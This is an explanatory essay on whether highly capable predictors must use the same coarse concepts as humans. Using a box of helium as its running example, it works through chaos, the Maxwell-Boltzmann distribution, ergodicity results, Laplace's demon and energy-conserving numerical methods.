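# Whether capable predictors must share the same high-level abstractions about the world

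## What the question asks

People forecast the world with coarse concepts such as energy, temperature, tree and belief, which leave out nearly all the underlying physical detail. Physicists, philosophers and, more recently, AI researchers have asked in different forms whether a far more capable forecaster would have to use the same concepts. The usual simple example is a box of gas. An engineer who wants to know tomorrow's pressure and temperature in a sealed, insulated litre of helium can calculate them from three numbers: the total energy, the volume and the number of atoms. (The pressure, for instance, is two thirds of the energy divided by the volume.) A predictor with much finer instruments and vastly more computing power might instead follow all $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ atoms individually, and the question is whether it would still have to use energy.

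The answer depends on what "have to", "use" and "capable" mean, and people who disagree about it often mean different things.

### Terms

A *predictor* is any system that turns information about the world into forecasts, such as the engineer, a weather program or an idealised being that knows everything. The *microstate* of the helium is its complete physical state, which in classical physics means the position and velocity of every atom, or about $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ numbers. A *macrostate* is a group of many microstates, such as all those with the same energy, volume and number of atoms.

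*Coarse-graining* means replacing a detailed description with one that lumps many detailed states together. Most ways of doing this are useless for prediction. For example, keeping only the velocities of every thousandth atom would tell us little about what will happen tomorrow. An *abstraction* is a summary that discards most detail but keeps what is needed for some range of predictions. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a critical review of research on this question, uses the example of a computer. The voltages at certain points in its chips predict what it will do almost as well as the movements of all its electrons, and for most purposes an idealised logical circuit does too.

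A *conserved quantity* is a quantity that stays constant as a system changes. Collisions in the insulated box pass energy from atom to atom, but their total energy stays the same. A *latent variable* is a part of a predictor's model that is not observed directly but explains what is observed, as an infection explains a fever and a cough.

A *world model* is the part of a system that encodes how its environment behaves, such as the engineer's gas laws. Usage varies. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says researchers apply the term to video generators and learned simulators, among other things, and adds that a model need only capture the properties its purpose requires. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, count a network as having a world model if it encodes the present state of the world in a suitable way. Richens,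 Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, also require the dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state given the present state and an action. In the helium example, knowing today's energy falls under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, while Richens, Abel and colleagues' definition also covers knowing that tomorrow's energy will be the same.

### Where the question comes from

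In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every position and force and could calculate the whole future from them. Such a being would seem not to need coarse concepts. The present debate comes mostly from AI safety. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, proposed in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021) that the physical world contains subsystems whose relevance to distant things can be captured in a summary much smaller than a full description of the subsystem. For example, distant parts of a machine respond to a gear's rotation and hardly at all to the jitter of its atoms. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is the claim that the world abstracts well in this way, that a wide variety of minds converge on roughly the same summaries, and that these are the concepts people already have. The question mattered to Wentworth because people value trees, cars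 and other people, not arrangements of atoms as such, and an AI system might have nothing inside it that corresponds to a tree.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute restated the idea in 2023 using the example of a box of gas. Even a superintelligence, it seems, would need the concept of energy unless it could simulate the whole box. Soares hoped that trees and windows might turn out to be somewhat like energy in this way, but he was not persuaded that Wentworth's mathematics showed this.

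In machine learning, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposed a similar idea. It suggested that neural networks with different training data and objectives are coming to encode their inputs in similar ways, and that they are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. But according to Landau and Keren's *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), much of the reported similarity disappeared when *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) controlled for the fact that larger networks can resemble each other more by chance, though some local similarity remained.

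### Four claims

The natural abstraction hypothesis bundles together claims that can be true or false separately. For the question about capable predictors, four of them matter:

1. The world has good summaries.
2. A capable predictor must use them.
3. Different predictors use the same ones.
4. The ones they use are the human ones.

Chan, Lang and Jenner divide the hypothesis into finer claims, which match this list fairly well. They start from the claim that the universe abstracts well (claim 0), and regard some version of it as uncontentious. They don't list the second claim separately, but it appears as the premise that cognitive systems are much smaller than the universe and so have to discard detail somehow. This premise is hard to deny, but it is weaker than the second claim because it applies only to small predictors and doesn't determine which summary they must use.

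For predictors to agree, three sub-claims must hold. The first (1a) is that most cognitive systems draw on the same small pool of information. Different observers of a gear may track its angle, speed, mass or temperature, but none tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom. Concepts could still vary endlessly, because a system could track a blend of speed $\omega$ and temperature $T$, such as $\omega^{\alpha} T^{\beta}$, and each choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would give a slightly different concept. The second sub-claim (1b) is therefore that the concepts in use are roughly discrete, so they include speed and temperature but not the blends. Two predictors might still use different concepts and have none in common, so the third (1c) is that general-purpose systems *can* learn all of these concepts when they need to, as someone who has never seen snow learns the concept from a few examples.

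The human part (1d) is that people and machine-learning models both belong to this large class of systems. This does not imply that people already have every natural abstraction. Chan, Lang and Jenner also describe a second group of claims (2a to 2d), which are mathematical. Under these claims, natural abstractions are functions of redundant information, meaning information that many separate parts of a system each carry, and such information is scarce because of local interactions, noise and chaos (the exponential growth of small differences between starting states). This account could be wrong even if predictors do converge.

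The word "most" in these claims makes the hypothesis a statement about a population of minds. A single capable predictor that did not use the concept of energy would refute the claim that capable predictors *must* use it, but not the claim that most do. The population is also vaguely defined. Wentworth's working guess, as the review reports it, is "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which plausibly includes brains and trained networks but excludes Laplace's intellect.

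Even if the world can be summarized well, minds may not use those summaries. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth described abstraction as mostly a matter of the structure of the world, and treated the idea that selection would shape a system's internals to match as a further, non-trivial claim. It is also unsafe to infer the world's structure from the concepts that minds share. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares shared concepts to the shared body shape of sharks and dolphins. Both animals needed to move fast through water and had a backbone to build on, while squid had no backbone and took a different form. Two image classifiers may likewise agree about apples because they had similar photographs, architectures and training. To find out whether the agreement comes from apples themselves, someone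 would have to vary the learners and see whether they still agree.

### Three strengths of "share"

Suppose the engineer's concept is energy and the other predictor is a machine. Let $w$ be the microstate of the box and $c(w)$ its energy. The machine observes the box, enters an internal state $z(w)$ and issues forecasts $y(w)$. We can distinguish three conditions for the machine to share the engineer's concept.

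- The concept is *recoverable* if someone could compute it from the machine's internal state: there is a function $g$ such that $g(z(w)) = c(w)$ for every $w$.
- The concept is *mediating* if the machine's forecasts depend on the world only through it: there is a function $h$ such that $y(w) = h(c(w))$ for every $w$. Two microstates with the same energy then always get the same forecast.
- The concept is *explicit* if the machine's internal state has a part that stands for it and that the machine reasons with. A simple rule reads the value $c(w)$ off that part, and changing the part alone, from one energy to another, changes the forecasts to those that suit the new energy.

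Real systems meet these conditions only approximately, and the second always relates to some range of forecasts. The conditions come apart even for the helium, with its volume and number of atoms fixed:

| Predictor | Recoverable | Mediating | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who calculates pressure from energy | yes | yes | yes |
| Table that lists a pressure for every microstate | yes | yes | no |
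| Switch that trips if the pressure will pass a limit | no | yes | no |
| Simulator that follows every atom | yes | no | no |

The simulator holds all the positions and velocities, so anyone can recover the total energy by adding up the atoms' kinetic energies. But it forecasts different atomic positions for different microstates of equal energy, and it may never compute the total itself. A mediating concept need not be recoverable. For example, the switch's output depends on energy alone but indicates only which side of a threshold the energy is on. If different energies always led to different forecasts, $h$ would have an inverse, and the energy would be recoverable from the forecasts. An explicit concept is always recoverable but need not be mediating, since a machine can reason with the energy and also track air currents.

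Recoverability is easy to achieve unless something restricts $g$. Li and colleagues therefore say that a network *contains* a world model only if a function from a class of simple ones, fixed in advance, can recover the model from the network's internal state. Their example is a network that other researchers trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which the activity of a single neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. They also require that no equally simple function can recover the same information from the raw input, since finding it inside the network would then reveal nothing about what the network learned. For example, a network that receives a thermometer reading as input does not count as containing a model of temperature just because the reading can be recovered from its internal state.

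For a network to *use* a world model, in their terms, its output must factor through the model, meaning the model's state is enough to determine that output. This definition combines recoverability by a simple rule with mediation. They do not infer any of this from good forecasts alone, and give the example of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a stored table of move sequences. The table of pressures above is the same kind of lookup table, for helium.

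The requirement that a system use its explicit concepts has a counterpart in philosophy. Landau and Keren draw on Jerry Fodor's *disjunction problem*. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in bad light. Correlation alone cannot settle whether the state stands for "dog" or for "dog or badly lit horse". On the theories they favour, the answer depends on what the rest of the system does with the state. Intervening on the state, as the third condition requires, is one way to find out, though it may not settle every dispute about content.

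### Four ways of being capable

A predictor can exceed the engineer in at least four ways. It can have *more data*, such as positions measured to more decimal places. It can have *more computing*, which lets it follow more collisions from the same measurements. It can have *unlimited data and computing*, like Laplace's intellect. Or it can have *more general goals*, which require it to do well at many tasks instead of one.

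Richens and colleagues give the fourth a precise form. Their agent acts in an environment with finitely many states, all of which it can observe, and pursues goals that consist of up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence. It counts as competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. They prove that an outside procedure can then estimate the probability $P$ of any transition between states, just by offering the agent choices between goals and noting what it does. The error is at most

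$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability one half and a failure rate $\delta$ of 10%, the error bound is about 0.11 when the agent can handle 51 sub-goals and about 0.03 when it can handle 501. If an agent is optimal only for goals it can reach with its next action, no procedure can extract a non-trivial estimate from its choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and, as its title indicates, to agents that see only part of their environment.

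In the terms above, this theorem is about recoverability. The transition probabilities can be computed from the agent's behavior, whether or not the agent reasons with them. The theorem also takes the list of states as given, so it leaves open which coarse concepts, if any, the agent would form for itself.

The four kinds of capability need not affect a predictor's summaries in the same way. More computing power lets a predictor keep track of more detail, so it has less need to summarise. A predictor with more goals needs summaries that cover a wider range of facts. For example, to forecast only the pressure of helium in a box of known volume, a predictor needs just the energy of the gas. If it must also forecast the temperature, it needs the number of atoms too, and if someone fits a loudspeaker into the wall, it will need to know how the density varies from place to place.

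## Why energy still predicts a gas after the details are lost

Soares argues that energy helps predict even a single particle's velocity. This is more surprising than a coarse quantity predicting a gas's pressure, which averages over an enormous number of atoms. Suppose someone numbers the particles in a box of gas, measures the starting state to finite precision, and tries to forecast the velocity of particle 57 after a long time. A predictor with precise enough measurements and enough computing power could follow every collision and get the answer right. Otherwise, Soares says, the best forecast is probably a *Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution*, a bell-shaped spread of velocities whose width depends only on the average energy per particle.

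The key claim is that almost no forecasts fall between these two in accuracy. A predictor that is still learning physics will improve until it reaches the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution, but a slightly smarter one won't discover a "double-energy" that does better. The next real gain requires simulating the whole history exactly. This is why Soares thinks even a superintelligence would need the concept of energy, or something equivalent to it.

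Soares offered this as a sketch and guessed that a proof could start from chaos or ergodicity. Most of the pieces of such a proof exist, though some are missing for a real gas. The sketch also needs a small correction because it uses an ideal gas, whose particles never collide, as Frigg and Werndl (2011) point out in *Explaining Thermodynamic-Like Behaviour In Terms of Epsilon-Ergodicity*. Particle 57 would bounce between the walls at the same speed forever, so its speed today would perfectly predict its speed tomorrow. The argument needs collisions, and the simplest gas that has them consists of *hard spheres*, which behave like tiny billiard balls that lose no energy when they bounce.

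### How fast small errors grow

Wentworth uses a row of billiard balls to show why the details become unpredictable. Each ball has radius $R$, and the centres of neighbouring balls are a distance $L$ apart. A player shoots the first ball along the row but gets the direction wrong by a small angle $\Delta\theta$. The ball travels a distance $L - 2R$ before it touches the next one, and by then its centre is off the line by $(L-2R)\,\Delta\theta$. At contact the two centres are $2R$ apart, so the line that joins them is tilted by the ratio of these two lengths. A smooth ball pushes the next one along that line, so the second ball sets off with an angular error of

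$$\Delta\theta' = \frac{L-2R}{2R}\,\Delta\theta \approx \frac{L}{2R}\,\Delta\theta .$$

The approximation holds when the gaps are much wider than the balls. Each later collision multiplies the error by about the same factor, so after $k$ collisions the error is about $(L/2R)^k\,\Delta\theta$. This growth makes the system chaotic, and glancing collisions amplify the error more than head-on ones.

To apply this to air we need a value for $L$. The distance between neighbouring molecules is the wrong choice, because a molecule flies past many neighbours before it hits one. A McGraw Hill physics text puts neighbours about 4 nanometres apart and the average distance between collisions at about 25 times that. The *U.S. Standard Atmosphere*, a reference model from 1976, gives more exact figures for air at sea level: 66.3 nanometres between collisions, an effective molecular diameter of 0.365 nanometres,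 and 6.9 billion collisions per second for each molecule. Each collision therefore multiplies the error by about 180. (Van Bramer (1998) calculates a path of 71.7 nanometres at 25 °C for a slightly smaller molecule, which makes the factor about 200.)

Suppose we know a molecule's direction to within $10^{-30}$ radians, far more precisely than any instrument can measure. After 13 collisions, which take about two nanoseconds, the error is about a quarter of a radian, or 14 degrees. After one more collision, we can no longer usefully predict the molecule's direction.

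By the same arithmetic, any predictor short of a perfect simulation can improve only slightly on the Maxwell-Boltzmann forecast. Making its measurements a million times finer lets it follow the molecule for fewer than three extra collisions, or about 0.4 nanoseconds. To forecast a single microsecond ahead, it would need nearly 16,000 correct decimal digits in the starting angle.

Even these figures are probably too generous, because they follow one error down one chain of collisions, while a molecule in a gas also picks up the errors of the molecules it hits. In *Largest Lyapunov Exponent for Many Particle Systems at Low Densities*, van Zon, van Beijeren and Dellago modeled this by giving each particle an imaginary watch that counts how many times its error has been amplified. When two particles collide, both watches move to one more than the higher reading. In a large, dilute gas, the watches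 eventually advance about 4.3 steps in the average time between a particle's collisions, whereas an older estimate by the physicist Nikolai Krylov implied one step. Simulations of hard disks and spheres agreed well with the model. At that long-run rate, the estimate of two nanoseconds falls to roughly half a nanosecond.

An exponentially growing error doesn't always ruin a forecast. If a culture of 1,000 cells doubles every hour and the initial count is off by 1%, the error grows from 10 cells to about 10,000 in ten hours, but it is still 1% of the population. But a direction has a limited range, so once the error covers the full circle, the forecast no longer gives any information about the direction.

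### Where the information goes

Collisions between hard spheres are reversible, meaning that the same motion run backwards would obey the same laws. Two different microstates never turn into the same one, so the dynamics can't destroy information, yet a very precise measurement becomes useless within nanoseconds.

Knowing the starting angle to within $10^{-30}$ means knowing roughly the first 100 bits of its binary expansion. A collision that multiplies differences by 180 shifts the expansion about 7.5 places to the left, so the large-scale direction after the collision depends on bits 7 or 8 places further along than before. After about 13 collisions, it depends on unmeasured bits beyond the hundredth.

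The first 100 bits still constrain how the leading digits of the later positions and velocities relate to far less significant digits, but they give almost no information about the leading digits alone. Wentworth compares this to learning only that two coins flipped in secret landed the same way up, which gives one bit of information about the pair but none about either coin on its own.

We can also see this geometrically. The microstates that fit the initial measurement form a small blob in the space of possible microstates. The dynamics preserve the blob's volume but stretch it into an ever thinner thread, which winds through the whole region it can reach. Measured with any instrument of limited resolution, the thread would appear evenly spread over that region.

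The thread can't reach every possible state, however, because each microstate in it keeps its initial energy. If a predictor's estimate of the total energy is accurate to within 1% today, it will still be accurate to within 1% tomorrow. Collisions don't amplify errors in the total energy as they do errors in the angles.

### Deriving the forecast

If only the energy remains useful, the forecast for particle 57 follows from counting. For $N$ hard spheres of mass $m$ the total energy is

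$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}m\left(v_1^2 + v_2^2 + \dots + v_N^2\right).$$

Each velocity has three components, so the gas has $3N$ of them, and the combinations with energy $E$ form the surface of a sphere of radius $\sqrt{2E/m}$ in $3N$ dimensions. Probability spread evenly over this surface stays even because the dynamics preserve volume, and the stretched thread looks more and more like this even spread. The positions don't enter the calculation because the energy of hard spheres doesn't depend on their arrangement.

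Suppose particle 57 has velocity $v$. The other particles must then have energy $E' = E - \tfrac12 mv^2$ between them. The number of ways to achieve this is proportional to the volume of a thin shell in the space of their $3N-3$ velocity components. The volume with energy *up to* $E'$ grows as $E'^{(3N-3)/2}$, so the volume of the shell *at* $E'$ grows as the derivative of this, $E'^{(3N-5)/2}$. Dividing by a constant gives

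$$p(v) \propto \left(1 - \frac{mv^2}{2E}\right)^{(3N-5)/2}.$$

*Velocity and energy distributions in microcanonical ensembles of hard spheres* (Scalas, Gabriel and colleagues, 2012) derives the same formula differently. Particle 57 is unlikely to have a high speed because that would leave less energy for the other particles, and a smaller amount of energy can be divided among them in fewer ways.

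For a large gas we can write $E = N\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average energy per particle. Since $(1 - x/N)^N$ approaches $e^{-x}$ as $N$ grows, the formula becomes

$$p(v) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{3mv^2}{4\varepsilon}\right) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{mv^2}{2kT}\right), \qquad \varepsilon = \tfrac{3}{2}kT,$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. This is the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution. For a litre of helium at 20 °C and atmospheric pressure, the total energy of motion is about 152 joules. The forecast for each component of particle 57's velocity is then a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 780 metres per second. The forecast for particle 58 is identical.

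The bell curve is exact only for infinitely many particles. Two spheres in a simulated box without walls, with no overall drift, always move in opposite directions at equal speed. Scalas and colleagues show that each velocity component is then equally likely to take any value in its range, so its distribution is flat rather than bell-shaped. In their simulations of disks, standard statistical tests on two million velocity components could distinguish the distribution from a bell curve with 100 disks, but not with 1,000. *Configurational density of states of finite classical systems* (2025) finds the same convergence in a class of systems whose particles also have potential energy. In a litre of helium, the deviation from a bell curve is far too small to matter.

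### Why the walls matter

Elastic collisions conserve momentum as well as energy, but whether the forecast depends on momentum too is determined by the container. Mathematicians often study spheres on a *torus*, a box without walls in which a sphere that leaves through one face re-enters through the opposite face. Total momentum stays constant on a torus. If the gas as a whole is drifting to the right at 10 metres per second, it will still be drifting that way tomorrow, so a good forecast of particle 57's velocity has to be centred on that drift.

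When a sphere hits a wall of the box, it reverses the part of its velocity perpendicular to the wall and passes momentum to the box. Frigg and Werndl note that the spheres' total momentum is therefore not conserved. Any initial drift dies away, and its energy goes into the spheres' random motion. Energy is then the quantity to remember, given the fixed volume and number of spheres. In some other containers and materials, more quantities are conserved. For example, a perfectly smooth round flask would also preserve the gas's rotation.

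### Maximum entropy

There is a shorter way to get the same distribution, without any spheres or collisions. The entropy of a forecast $p(v)$,

$$S = -\int p(v)\,\ln p(v)\,d^3v,$$

measures how uncertain the forecast is. Suppose a predictor knows only that the average energy per particle is $\varepsilon$. Of all the distributions with that average, it should pick the one with the highest entropy, since any other would build in information that it doesn't have. The standard method for maximising a quantity under a constraint gives $\ln p(v) = \text{constant} - \beta \cdot \tfrac12 mv^2$, and the average energy comes out right only if $\beta = 3/2\varepsilon = 1/kT$. This is the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution again.

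The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed this approach in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957). He called the maximum-entropy estimate "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". He argued that it needs no physical justification and that it is still the best estimate from the available information even if an experiment disagrees with it.

Scalas and colleagues accept that maximum entropy gives the right distributions for hard spheres, but they attribute its success to the dynamics, which sample all the accessible states evenly. They warn that in biology or economics the same method could give wrong answers if nobody has studied the dynamics.

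The dynamics matter more than Jaynes's principle for the question about capable predictors. The principle gives a Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution if a predictor knows only the energy. But a capable predictor might initially know the position and velocity of every atom to 30 decimal places. If it maximised entropy subject to all of that, its forecast for the next tenth of a nanosecond would be much sharper than a Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution. The extra knowledge stops helping after a few nanoseconds because the dynamics are chaotic. The dynamics also determine which constraints the predictor should use. On a torus, a predictor that knew the drift but left it out would make worse forecasts than it needed to, however carefully it maximised entropy.

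### What predictors have to agree on

Once the details are useless, the best forecast for particle 57 depends on the starting microstate only through the energy. With the number of particles fixed, different energies give different forecasts, because the bell curve widens as the energy increases. So anyone who sees the forecast can work out the energy. In the terms introduced earlier, energy is both mediating and recoverable for any predictor that makes the best forecast.

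The predictor could store the temperature, the typical speed of an atom, or the square or logarithm of the energy instead of the energy itself. Any one-to-one function of energy would work as well, since a fixed formula converts each of these numbers into any other, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Predictors can therefore use different numbers, but they have to sort microstates into the same groups, with two microstates in the same group if they have the same energy.

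This concept of energy is much narrower than the physicist's, which connects the warmth of a gas with the height of a weight, the tension in a spring and the charge in a battery. A predictor that only forecasts particle 57 could store "780 metres per second" without connecting it to anything else. The argument also doesn't show that the predictor represents energy explicitly.

The quantity needed also depends on what is being predicted, as it did with pressure and temperature. If the number of particles can vary, the forecast for particle 57 depends on the energy per particle, not the total energy.

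### What mathematicians have proved

The argument assumes that small errors grow exponentially, the gas is ergodic, enough time passes, and the question is about one or a few particles. Mathematicians have proved much of this for hard spheres on a torus, but less for spheres in a box.

A gas is ergodic if, over a long time, it spends a share of its time in each region of the energy surface equal to that region's share of the volume. This has to be true for every starting state except a set of zero volume. Ludwig Boltzmann conjectured something similar about gases in the nineteenth century. According to *What mathematical billiards teach us about statistical physics?* (2020), his conjecture concerned a gas with an increasing number of particles, while the modern version, which Yakov Sinai stated in 1963, covers any fixed number of two or more. Sinai proved it for two disks in 1970. Simányi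 (2015) recounts in *Further Developments of Sinai's Ideas* that the general proof, for any number of balls on a torus, took until 2013. On a torus, the result holds when momentum as well as energy is fixed.

The main argument is by contradiction. If the gas were not ergodic, a barrier would divide the possible states into regions that no trajectory connects. Simányi showed that any such barrier would contain at least one state from which errors grow in the usual chaotic way. But an earlier theorem of Sinai and Nikolai Chernov implies that all the states close to such a state belong to a single region, so no such barrier can exist. This argument relied on an assumption about exceptional trajectories, such as those in which balls only graze each other. Simányi's *Singularities and nonhyperbolic manifolds do not coincide* (2012) supplied the missing step. Exponential error growth for hard balls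 on a torus had already been proved.

Simányi's *Ergodicity of Hard Spheres in a Box* proves ergodicity for two balls in a rectangular box. For more balls in a box with walls, Frigg and Werndl rely on computer simulations, which do find ergodic behaviour, and on the argument that walls should make the motion more random. This seems reasonable, but ergodicity is still an assumption for the walled box of helium that Soares describes.

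Real atoms are also softer than hard spheres and attract each other at a distance. Victor Donnay proved in 1999 that two particles with forces of roughly this kind can fail to be ergodic at some energies, because some of their orbits stay regular. Frigg and Werndl respond that the argument doesn't need strict ergodicity. They propose *epsilon-ergodicity*, which allows exceptions if the exceptional starting states occupy a tiny share of the volume. Simulations of many particles suggest that real gases meet this weaker condition, except at energies so low that classical physics no longer describes them.

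Some philosophers have doubted even this because of the KAM theorem (named after Kolmogorov, Arnold and Moser), which says that a perfectly regular system keeps most of its regular motion if the disturbance is small enough. Frigg and Werndl reply that the disturbance would have to be extremely small. They cite the physicist Ian Percival's estimate that one version of the proof, for a system with two degrees of freedom, requires a disturbance weaker than the gravitational effect of a bacterium in Australia on a football in Spain. The limit shrinks as the number of particles grows, and collisions between atoms are large disturbances. I think this answers the objection, but it doesn't prove that a real gas is epsilon-ergodic.

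Ergodicity concerns averages over time, so it is not enough to forecast a particular moment. For example, a bead that circles a ring at constant speed is ergodic because it spends equal time on every part of the ring, yet anyone who knows its position now can predict its position forever. The forecast for particle 57 needs the stronger property of *mixing*, which means that any blob of starting states eventually spreads evenly over the energy surface. Simányi notes that older results of Sinai's show that a hard-ball system that is ergodic is also mixing.

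Mixing only guarantees an even spread *eventually*, and the theorems don't give a time. Frigg and Werndl wrote in 2011 that there were no rigorous results on how long gases take to settle, although simulated hard-sphere gases did so after a few collisions per particle. *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (2026) explains how Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma derived the Boltzmann equation from colliding spheres in 2024. The equation describes how the distribution of single-particle positions and velocities in a dilute gas changes over time and approaches the Maxwell-Boltzmann form. Oscar Lanford had derived it fifty years earlier, but only for a small fraction of the average time between collisions. The 2024 proof works for as long as the equation has a smooth solution. It applies in an idealised limit of ever more and ever smaller spheres, so it doesn't give an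 exact waiting time for a particular litre of gas.

How long the details of a gas remain useful depends on what is being predicted. A molecule in still air loses its original direction within nanoseconds, but its position changes by a random walk with steps of about 66 nanometres. It needs about two trillion steps, which take more than five minutes, to wander 10 centimetres. During that time, knowing where the molecule started still helps to predict where it is.

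The restriction to one particle or a few is important because the lost details are still present in the relations between all the particles. Suppose a gas starts in the left half of a box and spreads out to fill it, then someone exactly reverses the velocity of every sphere. The spheres retrace their paths and gather in the left half again. A predictor that had kept only the energy would wrongly predict that the gas stays spread out. Josef Loschmidt raised this kind of case against Boltzmann in 1876.

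## What a perfect simulator could do without

A predictor that tracked every sphere in Loschmidt's reversed gas would forecast the gas correctly, and it might have no use for the concept of energy. The standard example of such a predictor is Laplace's all-knowing intellect, from *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902).

Laplace didn't expect anyone to become this intellect. He wrote that astronomy gives only a "feeble idea" of it and that the human mind will always remain infinitely far from it. He held that the path of a single molecule of air is as fixed as a planet's orbit, and that the only difference between them comes from our ignorance. People therefore need probability, which he called relative partly to this ignorance and partly to our knowledge. Neil Lawrence argues in *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) that Laplace's intellect was a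 straw man and that his real point was the need for probability. The physicist Jean Bricmont writes in *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?* that the discovery of chaos wouldn't by itself require changing a word of what Laplace wrote.

Laplace used three urns to illustrate how probability depends on what a person knows. One urn is full of black balls and the other two are full of white ones. Someone who knows only this should assign a probability of one third to drawing a black ball from urn C. Someone who also knows that urn A holds white balls should say one half, and someone who knows that both A and B do can be certain. Laplace's all-knowing intellect would never need the numbers one third and one half. If only predictors that lack data need probability, they might also be the only ones that need the concept of energy.

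Whether a predictor needs high-level abstractions depends on what it lacks. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) divides the demon's powers into three: unlimited computing power, knowledge of the true laws of motion and knowledge of the exact starting state. A predictor could have some of these without the others.

### Complete data and unlimited computing

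Suppose the intellect has all three and wants to forecast the litre of helium. It starts from the exact microstate $x$, which must include the atoms' velocities. (Laplace mentioned only forces and positions, an omission that *Strong Determinism* (2022) corrects.) The laws turn $x$ into a new microstate $\varphi_t(x)$ after a time $t$, and the forecast for particle 57 is that particle's velocity in $\varphi_t(x)$. This calculation doesn't group microstates by energy or in any other way.

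The intellect might still use energy in its laws of motion. Physicists often derive all the motion from one function, $H(x)$, which gives the total energy of each microstate. But the intellect could work from a list of forces instead. If those forces do no net work whenever the atoms return to where they started, then they can be derived from a potential energy function. Anyone could reconstruct that function from the list, up to a constant, but the intellect wouldn't have to.

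It does need something more when a person asks it a question in ordinary words, such as whether the helium will be warmer than 30 °C at noon. To answer, it needs a rule $q$ that assigns "yes" or "no" to every microstate, and the answer is then $q(\varphi_t(x))$. For temperature the rule is short: add up the atoms' kinetic energies, divide by $\tfrac32 Nk$ and compare the result with 30 °C. For the question of whether an old oak will blow down this winter, the rule has to sort every possible arrangement of atoms by whether the oak is still standing, and nobody knows how to write that rule out. (Daniel Dennett's imaginary Martians, who forecast people's movements atom by atom, face the same difficulty with beliefs.)

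The intellect could get around most of this by simulating the questioner too. It could add a copy of her to its simulated winter, looking at the spot where the oak stood, and read off what she says. The concept of an oak would then exist only in her simulated brain, which the intellect tracks only as atoms. It would still need a rule for which patterns of sound count as "yes", but that rule is far simpler than one for oaks.

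A raw forecast would not help a human questioner, because reading out the microstate of one litre of helium at a billion numbers a second would take almost five million years. Vastola (2020), in *Can Brazilian butterfly flaps destroy the universe?*, imagines a being that must answer people's questions intelligibly before they die, and therefore equips it to "parse coarse-grained language". A perfect simulator would need this ability only to answer questions, and could forecast every atom without it.

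### Finite data and unlimited computing

Frigg and colleagues also describe an apprentice who has the true laws and unlimited computing power but only imprecise measurements. She can't tell which microstate the system is in, so she assigns a probability $p_0(x)$ to each microstate $x$ that fits her data and computes how each one evolves. Her probability for any event is the total probability of the starting states that lead to it.

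Weather forecasters do a rough version of this. Since the early 1990s they have moved from single forecasts to *ensembles*, running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. If 60% of the runs predict rain in New York in a week, the forecast might be a 60% chance of rain, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains.

Suppose the apprentice applies this method to particle 57. She simulates every starting state that her measurements allow, notes the particle's final velocity in each, and averages the results. She never computes an energy. To see what she will get, though, we can sort her simulations by energy. Let $\rho(E)$ be the total probability that her data give to starting states with energy $E$. Each simulation keeps the energy it started with. If the gas is mixing, the simulations at each energy eventually spread evenly over all the states with that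 energy, and particle 57's velocities among them follow the distribution $p(v \mid E)$ that we derived by counting. Her long-run forecast is therefore

$$p(v) = \int p(v \mid E)\,\rho(E)\,dE .$$

If her data determined the energy exactly, this would be the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution. If her data determined the energy to within 1%, the distribution would be a blend of bell curves with standard deviations between about 776 and 784 metres per second.

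Her starting data affect this forecast only through $\rho(E)$. Two apprentices with quite different measurements will make the same long-run forecast if their measurements imply the same probabilities for the energy. In a large gas, different probabilities for the energy always give different forecasts, because the blended curve is a form of Laplace transform of $\rho$, which is invertible. The apprentice's method has no variable for energy, but her forecast contains exactly the information about energy that her data contained.

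Simulation also keeps information that an energy-only predictor throws away. If the apprentice knows about the reversal in Loschmidt's case, the gas will return to the left half of the box in all her simulations, and she will forecast this correctly.

### When the simulated energy drifts

The averaging works because the energy of each simulated gas stays constant. The true laws guarantee this, but a computer program that advances a system in small time steps may get the energy wrong even when it gets the details roughly right.

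A weight on a spring is the simplest example. In suitable units, its energy is $\tfrac12(q^2+p^2)$, where $q$ is its position and $p$ is its momentum. Euler's method, the oldest, replaces $q$ by $q + hp$ and $p$ by $p - hq$ at each time step of length $h$, which multiplies the energy by $1+h^2$. *Splitting and composition methods in the numerical integration of differential equations* (2008) illustrates this with a weight that starts at $q=4$, $p=0$ and a step length of $h = 1/10$. The energy grows by 1% per step, so it is 2.7 times the correct value after 100 steps and about 21,000 times the correct value after 1,000.

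The *symplectic* Euler method differs only in updating $p$ first and using the new $p$ to update $q$. Neither program calculates the energy, but the symplectic one exactly preserves the quantity $q^2 + p^2 - hqp$, which keeps the energy within about 5% of its true value however long the program runs.

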